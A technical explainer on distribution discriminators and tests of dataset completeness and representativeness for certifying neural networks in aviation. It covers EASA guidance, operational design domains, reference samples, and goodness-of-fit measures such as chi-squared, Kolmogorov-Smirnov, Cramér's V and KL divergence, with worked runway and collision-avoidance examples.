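# Distribution discriminators: testing whether a training dataset is complete for its operational domain

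## What a distribution discriminator decides

A distribution discriminator is a statistical test or trained model used to judge whether data come from the distribution of inputs a machine-learning system will meet in service. The name comes from aviation, where regulators and manufacturers have spent several years working out how to certify neural networks. Engineers can review the source code of ordinary avionics line by line, but not the millions of parameters a neural network learns from training examples. Much of the safety case therefore depends on showing that those examples are good enough.

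Suppose a camera system finds the runway for a light aircraft on approach, and its developers have 200,000 labelled training images. The count tells them very little about whether they have enough images of the right kinds. If all the images come from a hundred sunny approaches to five airfields, they hold far less information than their number suggests, and none about a wet runway under a low sun. The developers need to know which images the camera will receive in service and how often it will receive each kind. They also need a way to detect when their collection falls short.

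### Inputs, conditions and distributions

The input space, written X, is the set of inputs the model can accept. A colour image 512 pixels square consists of 786,432 numbers, and almost every combination of those numbers is noise that no camera will produce. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, identify three smaller regions within this space: inputs the model may receive in its intended use, such as images taken with a fly on the camera lens; inputs it may receive when another part of the system has failed, such as images taken through a cracked lens; and inputs an attacker may send.

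Developers need to know which inputs can occur and how often. Learning theory therefore attaches a probability distribution P to the input space X and works with the pair 𝒳 = (X, P). The true P, which describes the images the camera receives in service, is the operational distribution. If a tenth of those images show a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon, P gives such images a total probability of one tenth. Nobody can write down P for images in full, so developers test against a reference distribution, which is a stated substitute for P. They often represent it by a reference sample, a set of inputs gathered from the expected conditions, usually without labels and separately from the dataset under test.

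Engineers define the operational domain as the set of conditions in which people will use the whole system. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the designers have stated for the system or its learned component. In the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD for the learned component and builds it from operating parameters, which are named, measurable quantities such as distance, time of day or image brightness. Each parameter has a range and a distribution, and the range of one may depend on the value of another. For a real runway system, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) sets limits that include a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway and a sun more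 than 5 degrees above the horizon.

### Coverage, representativeness and completeness

Coverage is the share of the domain, measured by regions or by probability, in which the dataset has examples. Representativeness is how closely the dataset's proportions match those in the reference distribution. A dataset can have either without the other.

Suppose 199,000 of the 200,000 runway images show a high sun and 1,000 show a low one. Both conditions have examples, but low sun makes up a tenth of service and only a two-hundredth of the data. Now suppose the developers sample service conditions faithfully, and some kind of glare appears once in every 100,000 images. They should expect two examples of it, with about a 13.5% chance of getting none. Faithful sampling produces few examples of rare conditions, which are often the ones a safety assessor most wants to know about.

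The sources define completeness differently. EASA considers a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, where the project's own data quality requirements define "sufficiently". It defines representativeness separately. Balduzzi and colleagues include representativeness in completeness, which for them requires both enough data and independent sampling from the operational distribution. They apply both requirements to the training, validation and test sets. In their view, the amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the model and the strength of the guarantee the developers want.

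Ashmore and colleagues use a different set of distinctions, separating completeness from relevance and balance. A dataset of German road signs is not *relevant* to a car that will drive in Britain. A dataset is *balanced* if its classes are of similar size. *Completeness* concerns how the samples spread over the input domain, and whether "suitable distributions and combinations of features are present". Their example of an incomplete dataset is a set of animal pictures in which the background is inappropriately correlated with the type of animal. They also want completeness over failures and attacks, which the aviation definitions do not mention.

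The choice of definition matters once developers collect data deliberately. If they fly extra approaches under a low sun until half their images show one, the dataset may be complete by EASA's definition, though it is clearly unrepresentative. By the definition of Balduzzi and colleagues it is incomplete, because it clearly isn't an independent sample from a distribution in which low sun has a weight of one tenth. By the third definition the answer depends on the meaning of "suitable", which Ashmore and colleagues do not tie to frequency in service. They even note that adding inputs the system is very unlikely to encounter can make a dataset more relevant.

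Two teams could therefore hold the same dataset and the same evidence and report opposite results. It is clearer to define completeness as having enough data in every part of the operational domain, and representativeness as having matching proportions. The developers can then report that the extra flights improve completeness but reduce representativeness. Both properties are hard to measure. Ashmore and colleagues listed measuring completeness over the operational domain as an open challenge, and EASA's paper lists the lack of reliable information about the distributions as one of the main difficulties.

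### The guarantee that rests on the data

The reason to care about proportions at all is a theorem, or rather a family of them. Call the model's average error on its development data E_in, and its expected error over the operational distribution E_out. A generalisation guarantee then has this form, where D is a dataset of n inputs:

P( |E_out − E_in| < ε ) > 1 − δ, for D drawn independently from 𝒳

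The error on unseen inputs differs from the development error by less than ε with probability above 1 − δ, taken over the datasets the developers might have drawn. If δ is 0.01, fewer than one in a hundred such datasets would produce a gap of ε or more. In slides on its first project with the Swiss company Daedalean, EASA called this guarantee a crucial characteristic of "learning assurance", its term for the process of showing that a trained model will behave as intended.

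How small ε can be is another matter. One classical bound, which EASA quotes, is

ε = √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the model family, the largest number of points that models in the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. With 200,000 images, δ at 0.01 and d at 200, ε comes to about 0.09. Raise d to 20,000 and ε is about 0.55, which is close to useless for an error that runs from 0 to 1. EASA accepts that bounds of this sort are often too loose for large networks, and points to bounds that use a large separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity.

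The condition at the end of the first formula applies whichever bound is used. The data must be independent draws from the operational distribution. Consecutive video frames from one approach are not independent, since each is nearly a copy of the last, so 200,000 of them do not count as n = 200,000.

The harm from a wrong distribution is harder to notice. Suppose the runway model fails on 1% of high-sun images and 30% of low-sun ones. Its overall error is about 1.1% on the dataset with 1,000 low-sun images, but 3.9% in service, where a tenth of the images show a low sun. A test set that the developers split off from the same collection would have the same shortage of low-sun images, so it would also give an error of about 1.1%, and the guarantee would hold only for conditions in which the sun is nearly always high.

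More data of the same kind would not help. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses "estimation error" for the part of a model's error that arises because the training set is only a sample of the input space. A larger sample reduces that error only for the distribution it was drawn from. The paper's working group, with members from the aeronautics, rail and car industries, listed data quality and representativeness among its seven main challenges for certification.

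### Where the term comes from

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* introduced the distribution discriminator in section 6.2.8, after covering explicit lists of operating parameters in section 6.2.7. The report came out of the first joint project between EASA and Daedalean, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020. EASA presented the report as a first major step towards defining learning assurance.

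The two organisations returned to the subject in a second project, which ended in 2021. In the reissued report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) compare discriminators with parameter lists (section 5.1) and use a system that spots other aircraft as a worked example (section 6.1). They judge discriminators more powerful and less subject to human bias, but possibly less transparent.

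A list of parameters contains only what someone thought to include, and it has to stay short for the statistics to work. Developers can list altitude and hour of day, but not every field, car park and housing estate that might lie behind a runway. A discriminator that works on the images, or on features an algorithm has extracted from them, can detect a difference in backgrounds that nobody listed. However, it may return only a score, whereas developers know from a failed altitude check which flights to make next.

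The point about bias is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because people still choose the reference sample and a discriminator will inherit whatever they left out. The approaches are also not very distinct, since Cima and colleagues themselves treat a parameter list as the simplest way to reduce an image to a few numbers that a test can handle.

In EASA's restatement of the 2020 framework, any method of checking representativeness or completeness is a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. The function must return a high value for datasets from the right distribution and a low value for all others. These requirements are in tension, and both are necessary, because a function that always returned 1 would fully meet the first but be useless. EASA also wants developers to set the requirements before choosing the technique, so that they do not pick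 a test because their dataset passes it.

A distribution discriminator doesn't need labels, because whether an image comes from the right distribution is a separate question from where the runway is in it. Developers can therefore gather reference images in bulk without paying anyone to annotate them. Balduzzi and colleagues add that separating the two questions keeps the argument from becoming circular.

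The word "discriminator" is better known from generative adversarial networks, where it means a network that learns to tell real examples from the output of a second network, and in doing so trains the second network to produce better imitations. A distribution discriminator has no second network to train, and its assessment of the data is the end product.

### Judging a dataset and judging one input

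Cima and colleagues describe the requirement on data as double-sided, because both the design data and the inputs that arrive in service must come from the operational distribution. A discriminator has a different job for each side. During development, it tests whether a whole dataset matches the reference distribution. In flight, it tests whether a single incoming image is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the image does not come from the reference distribution. Cima and colleagues regard this second job as a runtime safety monitor.

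A tool that checks single images well may be unable to tell whether a dataset is complete, and vice versa. Suppose 200,000 images all show a high sun, so the collection lacks a tenth of what the camera will see. A monitor would pass every image, because each one is ordinary. Only a comparison of whole collections can expose the gap. A single picture of the inside of a hangar, however, would barely change a statistic over 200,000 images, though a monitor should catch it in flight.

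EASA's glossary defines out-of-distribution data by comparison with the *training set*. A detector built on that definition learns what the training set contains and flags data that differs from it, which is reasonable in flight if the training set was sound. Applied to the training set itself, the detector will accept it no matter what is missing, so a completeness check has to compare the dataset with something outside it.

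Simple range checks also miss what EASA calls a "novelty", an input that lies within every stated range of the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter that would have excluded it. For example, a runway half covered in drifting sand would be a novelty if the ODD had no parameter for sand.

### Evidence, never a definite yes

As Cima and colleagues state, no discriminator can give a definitive yes or no. It can raise a false alarm by rejecting data that belong to the reference distribution, or miss by accepting data that do not. Some of these errors are due to chance in sampling. The rest occur because images are hard to test directly. Most statistical methods work poorly with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so a discriminator usually works on an embedding, which maps each image to a shorter list of numbers.

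If a dataset is an independent draw from the operational distribution, its embedded version is an independent draw from the embedded distribution. A mismatch between the embeddings is therefore evidence of a mismatch between the images, but the images can differ even when their embeddings match. For example, if the embedding records only average brightness, replacing every runway photograph with a plain grey square of the same brightness would not change the test result. A richer embedding makes this kind of miss less likely but does not rule it out.

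A discriminator is therefore better at showing that a dataset is bad than at showing that it is good. The usual two-sample test makes this worse because it starts from the hypothesis that both sets of data came from the same distribution, and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. Twenty images will rarely provide enough, so a developer who takes "no difference found" to mean "complete" benefits from collecting too little data.

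Cima and colleagues take the opposite approach for a related set of checks, which examine the trained model for signs that the operational space was badly identified. The developer assumes a mismatch and gathers evidence until that assumption becomes hard to maintain. This approach seems better for datasets too, though it is harder to do, because a dataset can fail to match its operational domain in endless ways and no single test covers them all.

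The discriminator compares the dataset with the reference distribution. If the developers have misjudged what the camera will see in service, a dataset can match that reference closely, and so pass the test, but still be wrong for the aircraft.

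## Describing the operational domain and choosing what to test against

Before testing a dataset, developers must state what it should match. They first derive the operating parameters from the concept of operations, a plain description of who will use the system, for what purpose and in what surroundings. They then give each parameter a range and state how probable the combinations of values are. Finally, they collect a reference sample, because an image contains far more information than they could list as parameters.

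Developers who begin with the images they already own will probably describe those images instead of the operational domain, so their description will have the same gaps as the data.

### Parameters and ranges

Ranges should follow from the system's intended use. Cima and colleagues give the example of an aircraft-spotting system for aircraft that fly by sight in daylight, so its time of day ranges from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset. The aircraft may pitch by up to 30 degrees and roll by up to 60, and the system works from 300 feet above the ground. A dataset with no images from steep turns is therefore incomplete for this system, but this can be determined only after the roll range has been specified.

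Describing the operational domain of a learned component often takes different parameters from describing that of the aircraft around it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sets out a procedure for deriving the component's parameters from the aircraft's. Developers list the conditions for the whole system in a table, decide which matter to the component, and restate those in terms of the component's inputs.

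One example is a collision-avoidance component that advises pilots to climb or descend. The domain description omits absolute altitude because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the component's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds, so the difference can reach 10,000 feet. The developers then add sensor characteristics and facts about the task, such as the pilot's reaction time. They may search existing datasets for parameters they have missed, but Werner and colleagues warn against deriving the whole description from such data.

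Werner and colleagues accept that sorting the conditions is partly subjective, and they rely on experts to review the result. Anything missing from the table counts as irrelevant until someone shows otherwise. They criticise an earlier six-parameter description of the same task because it left out the type of aircraft, so the dataset could have included helicopters without breaking any limit.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data a component may encounter. It groups parameters into environmental ones, such as weather; operational ones, such as speed and altitude; and system health, which covers sensor failures and wear. System health is easy to forget, but if the system must keep working with a failed sensor, the dataset needs examples of that failure.

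They also classify data by where they lie relative to the ODD. In their example, a component handles takeoffs at speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. A takeoff at exactly Mach 0.4 is an edge case, because one parameter is at its limit. A corner case usually has several parameters at their limits, and some corners are impossible. For example, an aircraft can't be stationary on a runway at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. Developers who specify only a separate range for each parameter would therefore count an impossible corner as a gap in the data and might waste effort trying to fill it.

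The classification also exposes errors that a range check would miss. If a scaling mistake turns a record from 20,000 feet into one from 2,000 feet, the false value is still inside the ODD. Other errors are in the ODD itself. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so either the design excludes them or the limit is too low. Kaakai and colleagues leave engineers to decide which, and they ask for distributions only "when relevant", although judging a dataset's proportions always requires them.

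### The outside world and the image

Cima and colleagues separate parameters that describe the outside world, such as weather, location and the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation), from those that describe the image. For the image they suggest brightness (the average intensity of the pixels), contrast (the standard deviation of their grey levels) and entropy (how unpredictable the grey levels are, which tends to be higher where there is a lot of texture). Developers can also compute these on parts of an image, which is useful when the target is a distant aircraft that covers only a few pixels.

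Kaakai and colleagues list brightness and contrast as environmental parameters, alongside temperature and dust. Cima and colleagues separate image parameters from environmental ones, which seems more useful because a new camera can change the brightness of every image while the weather stays the same. The two kinds of parameter also need different evidence, since developers can look up how often an airport has fog but can only learn how bright its images will be by taking some with the right camera.

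It is tempting to leave brightness out, since software can normalise every image to the same average and spread before the model receives it. However, normalising does not restore information that the camera failed to capture. Suppose an image taken at dusk uses only the grey levels from 10 to 20, on a scale from 0 to 255. Subtracting 10 and multiplying by 25 spreads those levels from 0 to 250, so the picture may look as bright as one taken at noon, but it still has only 11 distinct levels. Its entropy is

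H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at level i. This is the same before and after the change and cannot exceed log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. An image that uses all 256 levels can reach 8 bits. The change has also multiplied the camera's noise by 25.

As Cima and colleagues point out, normalising only moves the variation to another parameter, perhaps one that nobody is tracking. Developers should therefore measure brightness and contrast on the raw images, and keep at least one measure that the normalisation does not change, such as entropy.

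### How probable each combination is

Suppose the runway system's domain includes fog, and 0.1% of landings take place in fog and 10% under a low sun. If fog and low sun are independent, one landing in 10,000 has both. If fog forms only when the sun is low, ten in 10,000 do. If it forms only at other times, none do. The separate distributions of fog and sun are the same in all three cases, so developers need the joint distribution to work out how many foggy, low-sun images the dataset should contain.

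The distribution should cover the correct outputs as well as the inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases performance requirements on the joint distribution of the two. For the runway system, this means knowing how often the runway appears in each part of the frame and what the images look like when it appears there.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible sources for these probabilities. Representative real-world data are the first choice, followed by data from a reference simulation, an assumption with a physical basis, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, developers should mark the distribution as undefined and investigate further. They should also record which source they used and why.

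In their case study, Stefani and colleagues had to rely on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. Some of these are well founded. For example, if a simulator records an encounter at a fixed rate as the time to closest approach runs down, each remaining second should appear about equally often. The assumption about relative altitude is weaker. It was a normal distribution spread over 2,800 feet in either direction, but most of the simulated data lay within 500 feet. The data covered about 90% of the intervals but still failed the test of proportions. It is unclear whether the problem lies in the data or the assumption, since the simulations staged near-collisions, in which the two aircraft are at similar altitudes.

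Werner and colleagues include a column for distributions in their table, but in their climb-or-descend example they fill it in only for the seven constant parameters and leave the other nine until the data have been collected. This is risky because developers might take those nine distributions from the dataset under test, which would then match its reference perfectly. The table also has no way to show that one parameter's range depends on another's. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, say such links can be almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather.

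*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to describe operational domains that starts from an ontology, a structured inventory of the things in a domain, their properties and their relations. Each property has a few classes, such as strong or weak wind, and choosing one class for every property defines one kind of situation. Wiesbrock then assigns a probability to each kind.

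A realistic domain has far too many kinds of situation for anyone to enter the probabilities by hand. Experts instead supply the distribution of each property alone, which they can often get from a weather service or railway institute. They then describe the dependencies as rules, such as "no snow when it is warm", or as rough curves, such as temperature rising towards midday and falling afterwards. An algorithm looks for a joint distribution that keeps the separate distributions and stays as close as possible to the curve. For temperature T, time of day t and a curve F, it chooses the joint distribution p that minimises

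Σ |T − F(t)| · p(T, t)

where the sum runs over all combinations of T and t. Real dependencies are looser than this, so the expert can add noise. With a great deal of noise, the two properties become independent.

This makes the assumptions explicit and lets developers draw test cases from the result, but the result still depends heavily on the experts' choices. If the rule is that fog goes with a low sun, the method gives ten landings in 10,000 with both when there is no noise, and one with the maximum noise. Because this one setting can change the number of such landings tenfold, someone has to check it against real records. Wiesbrock's railway example also makes generous simplifications, such as assuming that cars do not slow down near a crossing. No one has yet tested the method in depth on a concrete AI system.

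### Operational proportions or a balanced dataset

Developers also have to decide whether the dataset should match the operational distribution at all. Suppose they can collect 10,000 images, and fog makes up 0.1% of operating conditions. If they keep to operational proportions, they should expect about ten images in fog, which may be the most dangerous condition in the domain. If they instead collect half the images in fog, they will have plenty of fog, but any sensible test of proportions will reject the dataset because fog is 500 times as common in it as in operation.

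The best reference depends on what the data are for. For a training set, it should be a minimum number of varied examples in each region of the domain. Ten fog images in a set of 10,000 give a model very little to learn from, and failing on all ten would raise its average training error by only 0.1 percentage points, so training would do little to correct the problem. Werner and colleagues take a similar view when they ask for enough examples of sharp manoeuvres to keep a training set from consisting mostly of straight flight.

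Wiesbrock disagrees and wants training data in operational proportions too, but confusingly calls such data "balanced". The sampling requirement of Cima and colleagues also applies to training data. A guarantee based on the training error does require training data in operational proportions, but if developers base the guarantee on a separate test set, the training set can contain more fog than the operational domain.

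Adding foggy images to the training data may make a model of limited size slightly worse in clear weather as it improves in fog. Changing the proportions of the correct answers is more dangerous. If half the training images show no runway, when almost all images in service show one, the model may report "no runway" too often. Adding foggy images is safer because it doesn't change the runway's position in any given image. Developers should still check that the added images don't all show the runway in the same place.

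Test data have to support a claim about how a system performs in service, so they need to match operational proportions or have known weights that correct for the difference. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy on average, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio in Germany at about three dogs to four cats, which gives a true accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers could have got this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

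The same calculation works for fog. Let wₖ be the probability of region k in service and eₖ the model's error rate there. The error in service is then

E = Σ wₖ eₖ

Suppose the model fails on 20% of landings in fog and 1% of the others. The table gives the results the developers should expect from each test set, assuming the images are independent.

| Test set of 10,000 images | Images in fog | Unweighted error | Weighted error | Standard error of the fog failure rate |
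|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational proportions | 10 | 1.02% | 1.02% | 12.6 percentage points |
| Half in fog | 5,000 | 10.5% | 1.02% | 0.6 percentage points |

The first set gives the right overall error, but its ten fog images are too few to measure the fog failure rate well. The model would even have an 11% chance of passing all ten. The second set measures the fog failure rate well and, after weighting, also gives the right overall error, though with a slightly larger standard error (0.14 percentage points, against 0.10). If the developers later learn that fog occurs in 0.5% of landings, they can change the weight and get a new estimate of 1.1% for the overall error without collecting more data.

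A low overall error may not be enough. Wiesbrock describes a system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on a railway track. It could roughly meet that limit on average while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, so the limit has to apply to each group. A safety requirement should likewise apply to fog separately, which favours a test set with many fog images and known weights.

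Weights cannot help with a region that has no images, and they work only if the images within each region are typical of it. Five thousand images from two foggy mornings at one airfield, for example, do not represent fog in general. Wiesbrock's rule is to divide regions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though according to the paper this is hardly possible to do systematically. Developers should at least sample at random within each region and compare the fog images with a reference sample of fog.

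It helps to write separate references for the training set and the test set. Stefani and colleagues check proportions first and then combinations of parameters, and they send a dataset back for more data if it fails either check. If one dataset has to pass both, adding images to fill a rare combination can make the proportions wrong, and the developers may have to collect data and repeat the checks many times. Setting a minimum for each region in the training set and using known weights for the test set avoids this conflict.

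### Why the reference sample must be independent

Setting aside part of the existing collection is the easiest way to get a reference sample, but it is nearly useless for judging completeness because both parts will have the same gaps. If the developers split their flights at random into two halves, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will reject about one split in twenty, whether or not the collection contains any fog.

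Using different images from the same source has much the same problem. If a flying school gathers all the data and never flies in fog, its dataset and its reference sample will both lack fog, so they will match. Two samples from the same five airfields will share those airfields' surroundings, and two samples from one camera will share its faults.

Christensen and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a data collection can leave out. They automatically built descriptions of the ODD from recorded states of two collision-avoidance components, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal, and checked the descriptions against points they could classify as inside or outside the known ODD. Even at the most permissive setting, the descriptions included only 63% of the valid points for the vertical component and 66% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large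 parts of the domain. The test was fairly easy, since half of the points had been generated close to recorded states. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a description shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe, and that it excludes valid conditions missing from the recordings.

The reference sample should come from different flights and dates than the training dataset, and from airfields chosen to represent the whole domain. If possible, a second team should choose the flights, so that one group's habits do not shape both collections. The camera should be the same model that will fly in service, but a different unit from the one used for the training dataset. A different model would introduce differences unrelated to the dataset's gaps. Stefani and colleagues assume that the datasets are independent and do not test for it. A log of the flights, sites and cameras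 used for each collection would let an assessor check for overlap.

Even an independent reference sample may contain few or no examples of rare conditions. If 0.1% of landings are in fog, a sample of 1,000 landings has a 37% chance of containing none in fog, and about 3,000 landings are needed for a 95% chance of at least one. Airport weather records cover far more days than any flight campaign, so they are a better source for the frequency of fog. The developers can collect foggy approaches on purpose, separately from those in the dataset, to find out what fog looks like through the camera.

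## Testing coverage on named operating parameters

The simplest discriminators compare a dataset with its reference distribution one operating parameter at a time. Developers record a value for each image, such as the height of the sun, and use a goodness-of-fit test to check whether the values occur about as often as the reference requires.

### Two goodness-of-fit tests

EASA's guidance names both the chi-squared and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as ways to assess operating parameters. The chi-squared test works on counts. The developers divide a parameter's range into k bins and work out the probability pᵢ that the reference gives to each bin i. A dataset of n images should then have about npᵢ images in that bin. If it actually has Oᵢ, the statistic is

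χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / npᵢ

If the images are drawn independently from the reference, χ² approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The developers look up the value that χ² would then exceed only 5% of the time, and reject the dataset if its χ² is larger.

Suppose a tenth of landings take place under a low sun, and 80 of 1,000 images show one. The expected counts are 100 and 900, so χ² = 20²/100 + 20²/900 = 4.4. The 5% limit for two bins is 3.84, so the dataset fails. With 16 low-sun images out of 200, the proportion is the same but χ² is 0.9, so the dataset passes. The χ² approximation requires an expected count of about five or more in every bin, so finer bins require more data.

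The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids bins. Let F(x) be the share of the reference at or below a value x, and Fₙ(x) the share of the dataset. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

For large n, the developers reject the hypothesis that the data follow F at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36/√n. If they have a reference sample of m inputs instead of a formula for F, the limit is 1.36·√(1/n + 1/m). The test suits continuous quantities such as distance, but not unordered categories such as runway surface type.

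The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is good at detecting a shift in the bulk of the data but poor at detecting a gap at the end of the range. If a dataset lacks the most distant 1% of approaches but otherwise matches, the test statistic D is only about 0.01, and the developers need about 18,500 images to detect the gap. A chi-squared test that gives those approaches their own bin can detect it with about 500, because it divides each bin's squared deviation by the expected count, which is small for that bin.

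Both tests require independent images and a reference that the developers have not fitted to the dataset. Copying every image ten times multiplies χ² by ten without adding any information.

### Measuring the size of a mismatch

With enough data, a chi-squared test will reject a dataset for a difference that nobody cares about. Cramér's V corrects for this by dividing by the sample size. When comparing one dataset with a fixed reference, it is

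V = √(χ²/n)

The two low-sun datasets above both have a V of 0.067, although only the larger one failed the test.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch in another way. If P is the reference and Q the dataset, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the proportions match, and it grows fastest where the dataset has almost no data for conditions that the reference includes. Swapping P and Q changes the result. If 0.5% of images show a low sun when 10% should, the divergence is 0.21, but it is 0.08 with the two swapped.

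An empty bin makes the divergence infinite, so in their study of a collision-avoidance system, Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a probability of one in a million. This number can change the dataset's rating. If 100 bins are equally likely and the dataset leaves one empty but fills the others evenly, the divergence is 0.08. Using one in a billion instead raises it to 0.15, which moves the dataset from "good" to "moderate" on their scale.

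EASA sets no thresholds, so they devised that scale themselves. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure. The corresponding limits for V are 0.1 and 0.4. The table applies both measures to four imaginary datasets of 200,000 independent images, compared with a reference that has 10% low sun and 0.1% fog.

| Dataset | χ² (limit 3.84) | V | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
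| 9.8% low sun | 8.9 | 0.007 (excellent) | 0.00002 (excellent) |
| 8% low sun | 889 | 0.067 (excellent) | 0.003 (excellent) |
| 0.5% low sun | 20,056 | 0.317 (poor) | 0.209 (moderate) |
| One image in fog | 198 | 0.031 (excellent) | 0.004 (excellent) |

The chi-squared test rejects all four datasets, including the first, which is probably good enough for any purpose. The two measures of size give a sensible result for the first dataset, but they also rate the last one as excellent, although it has one foggy image where it should have 200. Both measures weight each bin by its probability, so a rare condition can hardly affect them. Stefani and colleagues also require at least one example in every bin, but the last dataset meets that requirement with its single foggy image.

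The developers should therefore also report the ratio of observed to expected images for each bin, and set a minimum count for the conditions that matter most to safety. Stefani and colleagues similarly suggest, as future work, a minimum sample size for each bin.

### Eight parameters of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues applied these measures to two neural networks that give vertical and horizontal advice on avoiding another aircraft (the intruder). The data came from earlier simulations not designed to cover the domain, with 1.97 million rows for each network. The simulated encounters began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft started to avoid the intruder at about 30 seconds.

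They began with the chi-squared test, which an earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace had used on the durations of flight phases. It rejected every parameter, even the vertical system's time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as it should have been. Changing the number of bins did not help, so they dropped the test as a criterion and kept the other two measures. The last column of the table was recalculated, as explained below.

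| System and parameter | Reference | Bins occupied | KL divergence | V, published | V, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.168 | 1.67 |
| Vertical: own climb or descent rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.236 | 2.35 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| Horizontal: distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
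| Horizontal: bearing of intruder | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.278 | 2.77 |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.556 | 5.54 |
| Horizontal: intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

Four of the eight parameters pass on the published figures. Altitude, climb rate and bearing fail badly on the KL divergence, but their V values are good or moderate. Stefani and colleagues attribute this disagreement to empty bins, which inflate the divergence. Empty bins can't fully explain the disagreement for bearing, because less than 1% of its bins are empty and they can add only about 0.05 to its divergence of 1.12.

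The published values of V seem to be too small for the formula in the paper. If V is 0.0013 for the first time parameter, χ² is at most 1.97 million × 0.0013², or about 3.3. The limit for 100 bins is about 123, so the parameter should have passed the chi-squared test easily, but the paper reports a decisive rejection. The KL divergence should also be close to V²/2 for small mismatches, but for distance to the intruder it is about a hundred times larger.

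An extra division of χ² by the number of bins minus one would explain both discrepancies. Undoing that division gives the values in the last column, where V can exceed 1 because its maximum for k equally likely bins is √(k − 1). Altitude, climb rate and bearing would then fail on both measures, distance to the intruder would drop from excellent to moderate, and only three parameters would pass. The argument that two measures are worth using because they disagree in useful ways would also be much weaker.

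Some of the domain's limits also seem to come from the data. In the horizontal system's simulations, the aircraft's own speed never varied, so the paper sets its range to a single value, 865 feet per second. In the vertical system's simulations, the intruder never climbed or descended, so the range for its vertical speed is also a single value. Elsewhere the data extend well beyond the domain. Times in the vertical system span almost four times the stated range of 40 seconds, and the measures exclude everything outside that range.

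Stefani and colleagues test the proportions first because adding data to correct them would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. The opposite order seems better, since adding data can cover missing combinations without removing any that are already covered.

### Why one parameter at a time is not enough

In a well-known story, designers believed they had trained a neural network to detect tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken at one time of day and all those without at another, and the network had learned to distinguish the times of day instead. Cima and colleagues call the story folklore, but the mistake is easy to make.

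A dataset might have 100 pictures of tanks taken in the morning and 100 pictures of empty scenes taken in the afternoon, while the reference has equal numbers of each kind of scene at each time. Half the pictures come from the morning and half contain a tank, so χ² is zero for each parameter tested separately. The joint table is very different from the reference because the dataset has no tanks in the afternoon and no empty scenes in the morning.

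| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 100 (expected 50) | 0 (expected 50) |
| No tank | 0 (expected 50) | 100 (expected 50) |

Each cell differs from its expected count by 50 and contributes 50²/50 = 50, so χ² is 200, well above the 5% limit of 7.8 for four cells. V is 1, and the KL divergence, with the same treatment of empty cells as before, is 5.9. All three measures detect the problem once the developers apply them to both parameters together.

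If the developers hold back some of these pictures as a test set, a network that responds only to the time of day will score 100% on it, but would be right half the time on the reference distribution. Cima and colleagues point out that the dataset breaks a simple requirement, that the data should be uniform over combinations of time of day and presence of a tank. Strictly, the combinations need not be equally common. If tanks appear in a tenth of scenes, they should appear in about a tenth of the morning scenes and a tenth of the afternoon ones.

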